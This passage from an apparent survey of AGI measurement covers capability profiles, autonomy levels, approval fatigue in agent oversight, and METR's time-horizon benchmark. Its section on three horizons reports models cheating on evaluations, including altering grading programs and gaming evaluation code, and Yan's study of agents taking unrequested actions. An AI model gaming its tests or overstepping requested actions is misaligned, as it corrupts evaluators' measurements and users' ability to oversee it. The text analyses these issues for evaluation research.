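In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team that included Morris returned to the missing benchmark in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper divides general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. It proposes that testers give a system several private tasks for each faculty and have an outside party check the tasks and results. Testers would then give the same tasks to a large sample of people and report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The result would be ten percentiles, with no overall level.

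The paper profiles only hypothetical systems, because many of the tests didn't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a hackathon on Kaggle, a data-science competition site, to help build the tests.

A profile removes the need for the word "most", because Burnell and colleagues check whether a system exceeds the human median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all ten (0.5^10). They are related in practice, so the true share is higher, but most people would still fail. The aggregation problem also arises within each faculty, because the tester has to combine several tasks into one score. A respectable score for reasoning could still hide a kind of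 reasoning that the system does very badly.

Burnell and colleagues rate a model and its harness together, because customers use them together and developers often don't disclose how each part works. But tools can change what a test measures. For example, a question about a historical event tests memory only if the system can't look up the answer. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving human participants the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer, but the question still doesn't test memory if participants and the system can both search for the answer.

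They don't treat creativity as a faculty. They argue that quality is too subjective, and that novelty and quality may just be features of intelligent behaviour in general. Their scheme includes "knowledge discovery", the ability to generate new hypotheses, experiments and solutions to scientific questions, as one of several kinds of problem solving, so a system could be weak at it and still have a good problem-solving score.

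Other researchers have also moved towards profiles and finer grades. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) assess AI systems in ten domains from a psychological theory of human intelligence and find their abilities highly uneven. They warn of "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to compensate for a weakness. For example, a model that can't retain anything new may seem to remember yesterday's work if the software running it supplies yesterday's notes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), as Lassiter and Bent report, object to Morris and colleagues' division of systems into narrow and general, and propose five levels of generality instead, the highest of which requires the full range of human cognitive tasks. Finer grades would help to distinguish a coding assistant from a system that can do most office work, but testers would still need an agreed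 list of tasks.

### When human percentiles stop being useful

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that "human-level" has no exact meaning. People differ widely in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way of combining abilities and no fixed budget of resources for the comparison. Morris and colleagues had similarly criticized an earlier definition of AGI for not specifying which tasks or which people to use. They chose skilled adults as their comparison group, whereas Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

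The same performance can fall at very different percentiles in the two samples, so a percentile means almost nothing without a description of the sample. Suppose 1% of the representative sample are trained translators, and an AI system translates better than half of them and everyone else in the sample. The system is then at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, which makes it competent, but at the 99.5th percentile of the representative sample. A representative sample suits abilities that nearly everyone has, such as attention, while a sample of skilled adults suits the work of a profession.

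Testing for high percentiles also requires many people. If a system beats all of 300 randomly chosen translators, a tester can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of translators are better (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). That is just enough for the exceptional level, and no sample could prove that a system outperforms every human. The OECD criticizes Google DeepMind's definition of superhuman AGI as difficult to measure for this kind of reason. The OECD's own scales have a similar weakness because they compare AI with average people in some places and with experts in others, which the OECD lists among the things it needs to fix.

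Percentiles also fail when no person can do the task. Morris and colleagues answer that a system with such a skill outperforms all humans by definition, and they give decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals as possible examples. This is consistent, but it makes the top level too easy to reach. A program that correctly interpreted one whale call in twenty would be rated superhuman, because people interpret none, and a later version that got nineteen right would have the same rating. Burnell and colleagues, who are more cautious, note that AI systems already have some abilities that people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings through lidar (laser distance measurement), but leave these to later versions of their framework. Measuring the result directly is more informative for tasks like these. AlphaFold's accuracy, for instance, is measured by how closely its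 predicted structures match those that laboratories find by experiment, which doesn't require testing a sample of people.

Unsolved problems are an extreme case because everyone in the human sample scores zero. A system either ties with all of them or beats them all, so its percentile shows only whether it solved the problem. The percentile can't distinguish a problem that experts had failed to solve for generations from one that nobody had tried.

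## Levels of autonomy defined by the part the human still plays

One way to rate an agent's autonomy is by what its user still has to do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's developer designs it to work without involving the user. The levels therefore measure what an agent is allowed to do alone more than what it is capable of, and a low level can suit a very capable agent.

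### The five user roles

| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who decides | What the user can stop or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | User | User; the agent acts only on request or with approval | Everything, because the user runs the task |
| 2, collaborator | User and agent | Each decides on their share of the work | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3, consultant | Agent, with the user's feedback | Agent, after asking about preferences | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
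| 4, approver | Agent | Agent, except on actions that need approval | Can refuse those actions, and can set beforehand which ones need approval |
| 5, observer | Agent | Agent | Can only shut the agent down |

Suppose a traveller wants a long weekend in Lisbon for under €900. At level 1, she chooses the dates and books the flight herself. The agent summarizes the baggage rules when she asks and may suggest a cheaper flight. At level 2, she and the agent draft a plan together and divide the work. The agent compares flights while she looks for a hotel, and she can take over the browser if it starts filling in the wrong dates.

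At level 3, the agent plans the trip and does the searching. It asks the user whether she would accept a stopover to save €80 and what she wants from a hotel. She can pause it and request a different neighbourhood, but the agent makes the change. At level 4, the agent picks the flight and hotel itself and asks for her help only when it needs her password or her approval to pay for them.

At level 5, the agent books and pays without asking. If the hotel's website rejects the card, the agent tries another way to pay or another hotel. The user can read the activity log and use the emergency off switch, but can't tell the agent to choose a different hotel. Switching it off won't refund a ticket it has already bought.

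Feng and colleagues classified some products as of June 2025. They placed Microsoft Copilot at level 1, OpenAI's agent Operator at level 2 (where the user is a collaborator), Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4. Their examples at level 5 were research systems, including Voyager and The AI Scientist.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level without changing its capability. They demonstrate this by following one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, through all five levels with the same model, tools and computer. A developer could similarly move the travel agent from level 5 to level 4 by adding a confirmation step before each payment.

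A low level can suit even a capable agent. A user who wants to learn a language gains little if the agent does all the translating, and in high-stakes work a person may need to remain accountable for each decision. Level 5 is harder to justify, because small errors can accumulate with nobody to correct them. Feng and colleagues think it may be reasonable in a closed simulation, or where the material is so complex that the user's involvement would worsen the result.

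The argument is right about what developers can choose, but capability still limits which choices work, as Google DeepMind acknowledged in the last column of its autonomy table.

### Certificates and assisted tests

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The body would run private tests before issuing the certificate. The body could be a government agency, a company or a nonprofit such as METR, which tests AI models.

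A certificate would help other developers combine agents. A group of level 1 agents would wait for one another's instructions, while a group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer them. Certificates could also improve safety rules that test only whether a system can complete a dangerous task alone. An agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to one that needs a single click of approval to do so, but only the first would pass a test of fully independent work.

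Keeping certificates current would be difficult. A new tool or environment invalidates the certificate, so an AI travel agent that gained access to bank transfers would need to be certified again. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster review for minor updates, but developers may update their products daily. Many products also let users turn off approvals, so their certificates would have to state the highest level of autonomy that any setting allows.

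Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI system is available to help. The tester sets a pass mark and first runs the agent without help. If the agent reaches the mark on all the main tasks, it is at level 5. Otherwise, the helper gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. The agent's level is therefore set by the least user involvement it needs to pass.

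The level depends heavily on T. Suppose an agent books 60% of test trips correctly on its own, 80% with approvals and 95% when the user also explains her preferences. The agent is at level 5 if T is 50%, level 4 if T is 75% and level 3 if T is 90%.

The test also measures something different from the design decision. It works well for a competent agent that stops before every payment, because that agent will stall in the first round and pass in the second. But an agent designed for level 5 that buys the first ticket it finds without asking will fail the first round if the tickets are usually wrong, and will receive a lower rating or none. A certificate is supposed to cap independent action, so the body issuing it would also need to check what the agent does without permission, whether or not it succeeds.

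### Agent profiles

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the levels of driving automation to agents in general. At A.0, a system can do only what its "principal" (the person or group it works for) dictates. At A.3, it does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4, it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight.

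"Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance" adds three dimensions to autonomy because autonomy alone doesn't show how much an agent can affect. Efficacy combines the size of an agent's impact with the kind of environment it acts in. Goal complexity runs from a single direct goal to goals that the agent generates itself, and generality covers the range of tasks. The four ratings together form a profile of the agent.

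| System | Autonomy (0–5) | Efficacy (0–5) | Goal complexity (0–5) | Generality (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy rating but different efficacy ratings, because a mistake by AlphaGo only loses a game of Go, while Claude can operate a computer. A profile describes a particular deployment, because the same model can have much greater efficacy once somebody connects it to a payment system.

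Some of the ratings are debatable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo A.3 because people start the games and handle technical problems, but it makes every decision during a game without human input, which seems closer to their definition of A.4. The efficacy scale also has no obvious place for the travel agent. It distinguishes simulated environments, "mediated" ones where the agent affects the world only through people, and physical ones where it handles objects. An agent that pays for a flight online fits none of these, although it spends real money.

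Translating between the two autonomy scales is also difficult. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses both to decide which products to include in its catalogue of 30 agents, and equates A.3 with level 2 on the scale of user roles. But an A.3 system does most tasks alone and needs input only on critical decisions, which looks closer to level 3, where the user is a consultant. Feng also co-wrote the user-role scale, so the mismatch probably comes from the definitions rather than from unfamiliarity with them.

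### Capability and permission on separate scales

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates capability and permission on separate five-level scales. Most of the authors work for ExxonMobil's technology and engineering company, and they wrote the framework for its internal reviews. They object that the scale of user roles gives no way to assess capability or weigh the consequences of giving an agent more freedom.

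| Level | Capability (C): what the system can do | Permission (A): what it may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognize patterns or reason simply when called | One bounded task each time a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Give advice, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a defined task | Carry out a workflow under supervision, with safeguards such as approval or the ability to undo actions |
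| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
| 5 | Monitor, adapt and run a whole operation | Make decisions under policies that people set beforehand |

Reviewers first rate the system's capability, which sets the highest permission level they may consider. They then choose a permission level at which the company accepts the risk. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

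When a user asks one of ExxonMobil's systems to "find and fix data gaps" in drilling data, it locates the missing data, examines the logs for a cause and starts a repair job. Zheng and colleagues rate each component C3 because it handles only a defined task, but they rate the whole system C4 because the components work together toward a broader goal. They deploy it at A3 because a bad repair job can corrupt other data. A person approves the consequential actions, and staff can check the results and reverse them. The researchers also consider A2 viable. At that level, the system would be allowed only to recommend a repair, even though it can make the entire repair itself.

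Their other example helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is rated C3 but may only give advice (A2), because installing the wrong equipment down a well is hard to undo. The two permission levels differ mainly because of the consequences of an error and how easily people can check the output.

The scales aren't fully independent, since a C1 system can never have more than A1 permission. Zheng and colleagues also write that a less capable system may get greater freedom within a tightly limited scope, which is hard to reconcile with that cap. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision. Giving that much permission to an agent with so little capability seems sensible. The cap may still be prudent for an oil company, but a general scale should allow for simple systems that can safely run unsupervised.

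The evidence for the framework is the company's own ratings of two systems. Zheng and colleagues leave it to later work to study how much ratings vary between reviewers.

### What usage data measure

Usage data show how much independence people actually give an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. One measure is the length of a turn, the time from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, so the growth was in a very small share of turns.

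Turn length reflects permission and habit as well as capability. Claude Code requires users to approve each action by default, so how long it works alone depends partly on whether they have changed that setting. A more capable model might shorten turns by finishing the same job sooner, while users who attempt larger projects would lengthen them. Turn length grew smoothly across model releases, and Anthropic argues that capability alone would have produced jumps. That argument is reasonable, but the product was also changing daily and attracting many new users, so the data can't separate the causes.

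Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But as Anthropic acknowledges, that figure measures human working time, whereas the length of a turn is the time the model spends running. Anthropic's internal data are more persuasive because they include results. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude judged both the difficulty of the tasks and whether they succeeded, and Anthropic's employees are not typical users.

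Experienced users of Claude Code are also more likely to let it approve all its own actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Growing trust probably explains some of the increase, but people who dislike working this way may also have stopped using the product before they reached 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead emphasizes that these users don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the data, since the rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about nine turns in ten run without interruption.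 Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has newer data from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The user does most of the planning, as at level 1, but the agent does far more of the work than a level 1 agent would, so this division doesn't fit neatly into any of the five user roles.

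The amount of work Claude Code did between instructions also depended on the user. In a typical novice session, each instruction led to about five actions, compared with 12 in an expert session. The difference remained after Anthropic accounted for the model family, the kind of work and the value of the task. Much of an agent's apparent autonomy therefore depends on how well its user can direct it. The study excludes sessions without a person, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of use, so it probably understates how independently Claude Code works overall.

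### Approval without review

Defining a level by the user's role doesn't guarantee that anyone performs that role. Feng and colleagues recognize this problem at level 4, asking how developers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping". Their definition of a user also includes other AI agents, so a level 4 system may have no human approver.

The best test of the problem is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action. In the second group, a model reviewed the actions instead. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something,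 and reading private information.

People who had to approve every action still let through about 40% of the actions that went beyond the request. The group that set rules let through about 60%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, 133 did so because somebody approved them.

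The rule-setting group saw about 11 approval prompts instead of 18, which suggests that fewer prompts alone don't make people more careful. Yan cautions that the designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the reason. Participants may also have approved some unrequested actions because they thought them useful, and they had no real money or files at stake. Even so, the people who reviewed actions one by one all had the same formal role, and they stopped only about 60% of the actions they were meant to catch.

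Reports from real use support this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the request. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Because the analysis covers only reports of trouble, it doesn't show how often approval fails.

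Fatigue is a likely cause. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported that they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped reviews under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore be poor evidence that users trust an agent. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argues for asking people to review only higher-impact or uncertain actions.

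Anthropic goes further and advises governments not to require approval of every action because, in its view, what matters is whether people can intervene when necessary. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from looser rules, but Yan's results support its doubts about approving every action. Being able to intervene doesn't guarantee that people will do so when necessary, either. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

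Users of two level 4 travel agents can therefore have very different oversight. One agent might ask "Approve payment?" twenty times a day, while the other asks once and shows the total price, the cancellation terms and a warning that the hotel is outside the area the traveller requested. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Shorter reviews could also mean that the user has become better at reviewing. A more direct check would be to plant unrequested actions among the real ones, as Yan did in the simulation, and report the share of planted actions that users reject, together with the agent's level.

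## Measuring autonomous action by the length of tasks completed

The scales of user roles show how much an agent is allowed to do alone, but measuring how much it can do requires a test in which nobody helps. The best-known such measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled people. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Because the result is a length of time, it seems well suited to checking whether an agent meets OpenAI's level 3, whose fuller definition requires agents to act for several days.

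### From tasks to a horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current version. METR first collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can grade. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, describes one of the longer tasks, in which the agent has to write payment-processing code that matches transactions across time zones and currencies without processing any twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took almost 24 hours on average to complete the task.

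Each task must be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

METR then hires professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours (√(1 × 4)). Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of the people who checked the task.

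Next, METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness for the model, then runs the resulting agent six times on each task in a larger test set. Each run has a limit on time and on how much text the model can process. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the probability of success from the logarithm of the human time. With time in base-2 logarithms, the curve is:

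p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H₅₀ − log₂ t)))

Here, t is the time a task takes a person, p(t) is the predicted probability that the agent completes it, and H₅₀ is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, sets how sharply success declines with each doubling of task length, and e is about 2.718. When t equals H₅₀, the exponent is zero, so p(t) is one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p(t) is 0.8.

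The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent runs. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a five-hour horizon might need only an hour for a task that takes a person five. An agent that checks a share price every hour for a week would show only a short horizon, because the same work would take a person only a few minutes.

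### What one model's horizon implies

On the original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The whole curve can be calculated from these two numbers. The percentages that follow were calculated this way and were not published by METR.

The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, which is 3.42 doublings. At 80% success, the odds are four to one, so the slope β is ln 4 / 3.42, or about 0.41. The formula then gives roughly 71% success on one-hour tasks, 43% on eight-hour tasks and 22% on forty-hour tasks. Success therefore declines slowly as tasks get longer, so the model will fail many tasks much shorter than its horizon and complete some that are much longer.

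The curve also hides irregularities in the results. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, pointed out that the model had completed only about a quarter of the two- to four-hour tasks but about half of the four- to sixteen-hour ones. The curve predicts about 57% at three hours. There may have been too few tasks in each group for the reversal to mean much, but the horizon is clearly a summary of the results, not a point at which the model starts to fail. METR's 95% confidence interval for the horizon was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

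METR finds that a 50% success rate falls between two extremes, having an even chance on every task and always completing half of the tasks but never the others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This pattern makes it less useful to run an agent again after a failure. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 75% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, assuming even odds on the third of tasks with mixed results, the figure is about 58%, because a second attempt doesn't help with the tasks GPT-5 always fails.

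The pattern also suggests that task length alone doesn't explain failure. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes the large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If every extra minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal error, the success rate would fall exponentially with task length, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon (log₂ 1.25 ≈ 0.32). For Claude Opus 4.5, that would be 93 minutes, but the measured figure was 27. The model probably failed some short tasks because they required something it couldn't do.

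### The series up to November 2026

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates of the 50% horizon for several earlier models: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). The later of these estimates are much less certain.

| Model | Tasks used | 50% horizon | Interval or warning |
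|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original suite | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 suite | About 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | January 2026 suite | At least 16 h | Beyond the suite's reliable range |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | January 2026 suite | 11.3 h, 71 h or over 270 h | Depends on the scoring of cheating |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 update | About one working week | Second-hand figure, quoted without an interval |

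The last row comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites a report by The Information on METR's latest update. METR published that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November.

The values in the table don't form one continuous series, because METR changed its tasks and its calculations. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured how long humans took on only five of those 31. It then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had already rated. GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320, although neither model had changed. Most of the new values were within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals were wide enough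 to allow large changes.

On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Comparing two models is therefore safest when both values come from the same edition of METR's results.

The estimated growth rate depends on where the trend line starts. The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. On the January 2026 suite, the doubling time was about 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 if it doubles every 196 days and by a factor of 17 if it doubles every 89 days. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the November update, which would mean a tenfold increase each year.

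Time horizons can double at a steady rate while ability improves unevenly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose fairly steadily at other lengths. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The time horizon has equal intervals, which most capability scales lack, but they are equal only in human time.

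### Running out of long tasks

To place a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. Only five of the 228 tasks in the January suite take people 16 hours or longer. If a model completes most of those five, its horizon depends on how quickly its success rate would decline on longer tasks, which the suite doesn't contain. A single task that is unusually easy or has a faulty grading program can then move the result by many hours.

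Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached this region in February 2026, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, which runs from most of a working day to more than a working week and a half. David Rein of METR insisted that "extremely noisy" was meant literally, Lee reports. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the recently expanded suite "nearly saturated". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The model may have been much better than Claude Opus 4.6, but the suite couldn't measure the difference.

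The November update adds far longer tasks, which should allow it to measure longer time horizons. But timing people becomes harder as tasks lengthen, since a forty-hour task takes a professional a week to attempt, and the attempt may still fail. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the human times for the added tasks as estimates. If experts overestimate how long these tasks take, the measured time horizon of every model that completes them will be too long.

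### Three horizons for one model

Models can also cheat on the tasks, for example by finding the grading program and altering their own result, or by exploiting a gap in the rules to pass without doing the work. METR usually counts such an attempt as a failure. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release in June 2026, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard harness. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of the test before publication.

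| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement, according to R&D World. The first puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the last is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The same dispute had arisen on a smaller scale with GPT-5.4. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports a horizon of 5.7 hours under the usual rule and 13 hours when cheating attempts are counted as successes.

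Each of the three ways of handling cheating has a drawback. Counting it as failure probably understates what the model can do, because the model might have completed some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had been unavailable. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts removed the data for some of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

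METR's usual rule is the most sensible one for a scale of autonomous action, because a customer who leaves an agent alone with a job wants the job done, and an agent that fakes the result has failed. A safety assessor who needs to know the most a model could do has more reason to look at the higher values too. In both cases, the published horizon should come with the rate of detected cheating, since reviewers may have missed some.

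### Turning a horizon into a level

A developer could use the time horizon to give OpenAI's level 3 a testable definition. In that definition, "several days" could mean three working days, or 24 hours of skilled work. It would also need a success rate and a domain. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on coding agents and the software business, makes a similar conversion. It converts horizons into workdays (8 hours), workweeks (40 hours), workmonths (167 hours) and workyears (2,000 hours), and extends the trend to estimate when models will reach each one.

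A claim that a model can "do a week's work" is incomplete without the success rate, which could easily decide what level the model reaches. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of about a working week is well above 24 hours, so it would reach level 3 for software if 50% success were enough. If its curve had the same slope as Claude Opus 4.5's, its 80% horizon would be under four hours, far short of level 3. The real slope may well be steeper or shallower.

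Marcus objects to the 50% bar and to measuring a problem's difficulty by the time a person needs to solve it. An employee who failed at half of the assigned tasks would probably not keep the job, so a 50% horizon is a poor guide to what a business can safely delegate. METR also reports the 80% horizon and finds that it has grown at a very similar rate. The 50% point is the easiest part of the curve to locate. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

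METR defends the trend well in its reply, but does not answer the objection to the level. If both horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and remain a factor of 10.7 apart, the 80% horizon will reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. That estimate is too far from most of the data to trust, and the model surely does some much longer tasks very reliably. Still, it shows that a 50% horizon of almost five hours is little assurance to someone who needs the work to be right nearly every time.

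Human time is easier to defend as a measure of difficulty, at least on average. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* acknowledges that AI struggles with some tasks that are quick for people, such as simple spatial reasoning, and quickly does others that would take people an extremely long time, but argues that the clear trend suggests METR is measuring something real. Fithian's results give some support to both points, since human time tracks difficulty for AI fairly well except on tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes.

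### What the tasks leave out

A worker who acts alone for several days usually has to deal with much that METR's tasks leave out. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes a list of these differences from METR's own paper. Automatic grading favours tasks that need few value judgments. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalise mistakes.

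The tasks don't penalize mistakes made along the way, so they are a poor test for an agent that spends money or deletes files. In a coding exercise, an agent can try ten faulty solutions and submit the eleventh. But an agent that books the wrong non-refundable flight has wasted the money even if it then books the right one. If runs with such mistakes counted as failures, the time horizon might be much shorter for the same model and tasks of the same length.

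METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and its later work found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still lack the documentation or structure that a colleague would need. OpenAI's figures for its own research are consistent with these findings. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October 2026.

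In November, METR added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to a Newsroom America report on an MIT Technology Review article. This is probably because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a score for each attempt, works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. If so, horizons on easily checked tasks could continue to grow quickly while judgment improves much more slowly.

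METR also warns that its human times don't represent experienced staff. The people it hires come to each task without any background, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project would be faster. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate that they could be up to ten times faster, so a week-long task on METR's scale might take a specialist half a day. The comparison is fair, as METR argues, because people and agents get the same limited background, but an employer usually wants to know how the agent compares with its existing staff.

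Witkin doubts that the benchmark reveals anything substantial, partly because he considers the people METR timed a small and biased sample. The sample is a real weakness for the longest tasks, most of which had no measured human time in January. But an error that made every task look twice as long would double every model's horizon and leave the doubling time unchanged. To create a false trend, the errors would have to vary with task length, and even then they could hardly account for the whole rise from 30 seconds to many hours. His criticism applies much more strongly to using the latest horizon to forecast which jobs AI can do.

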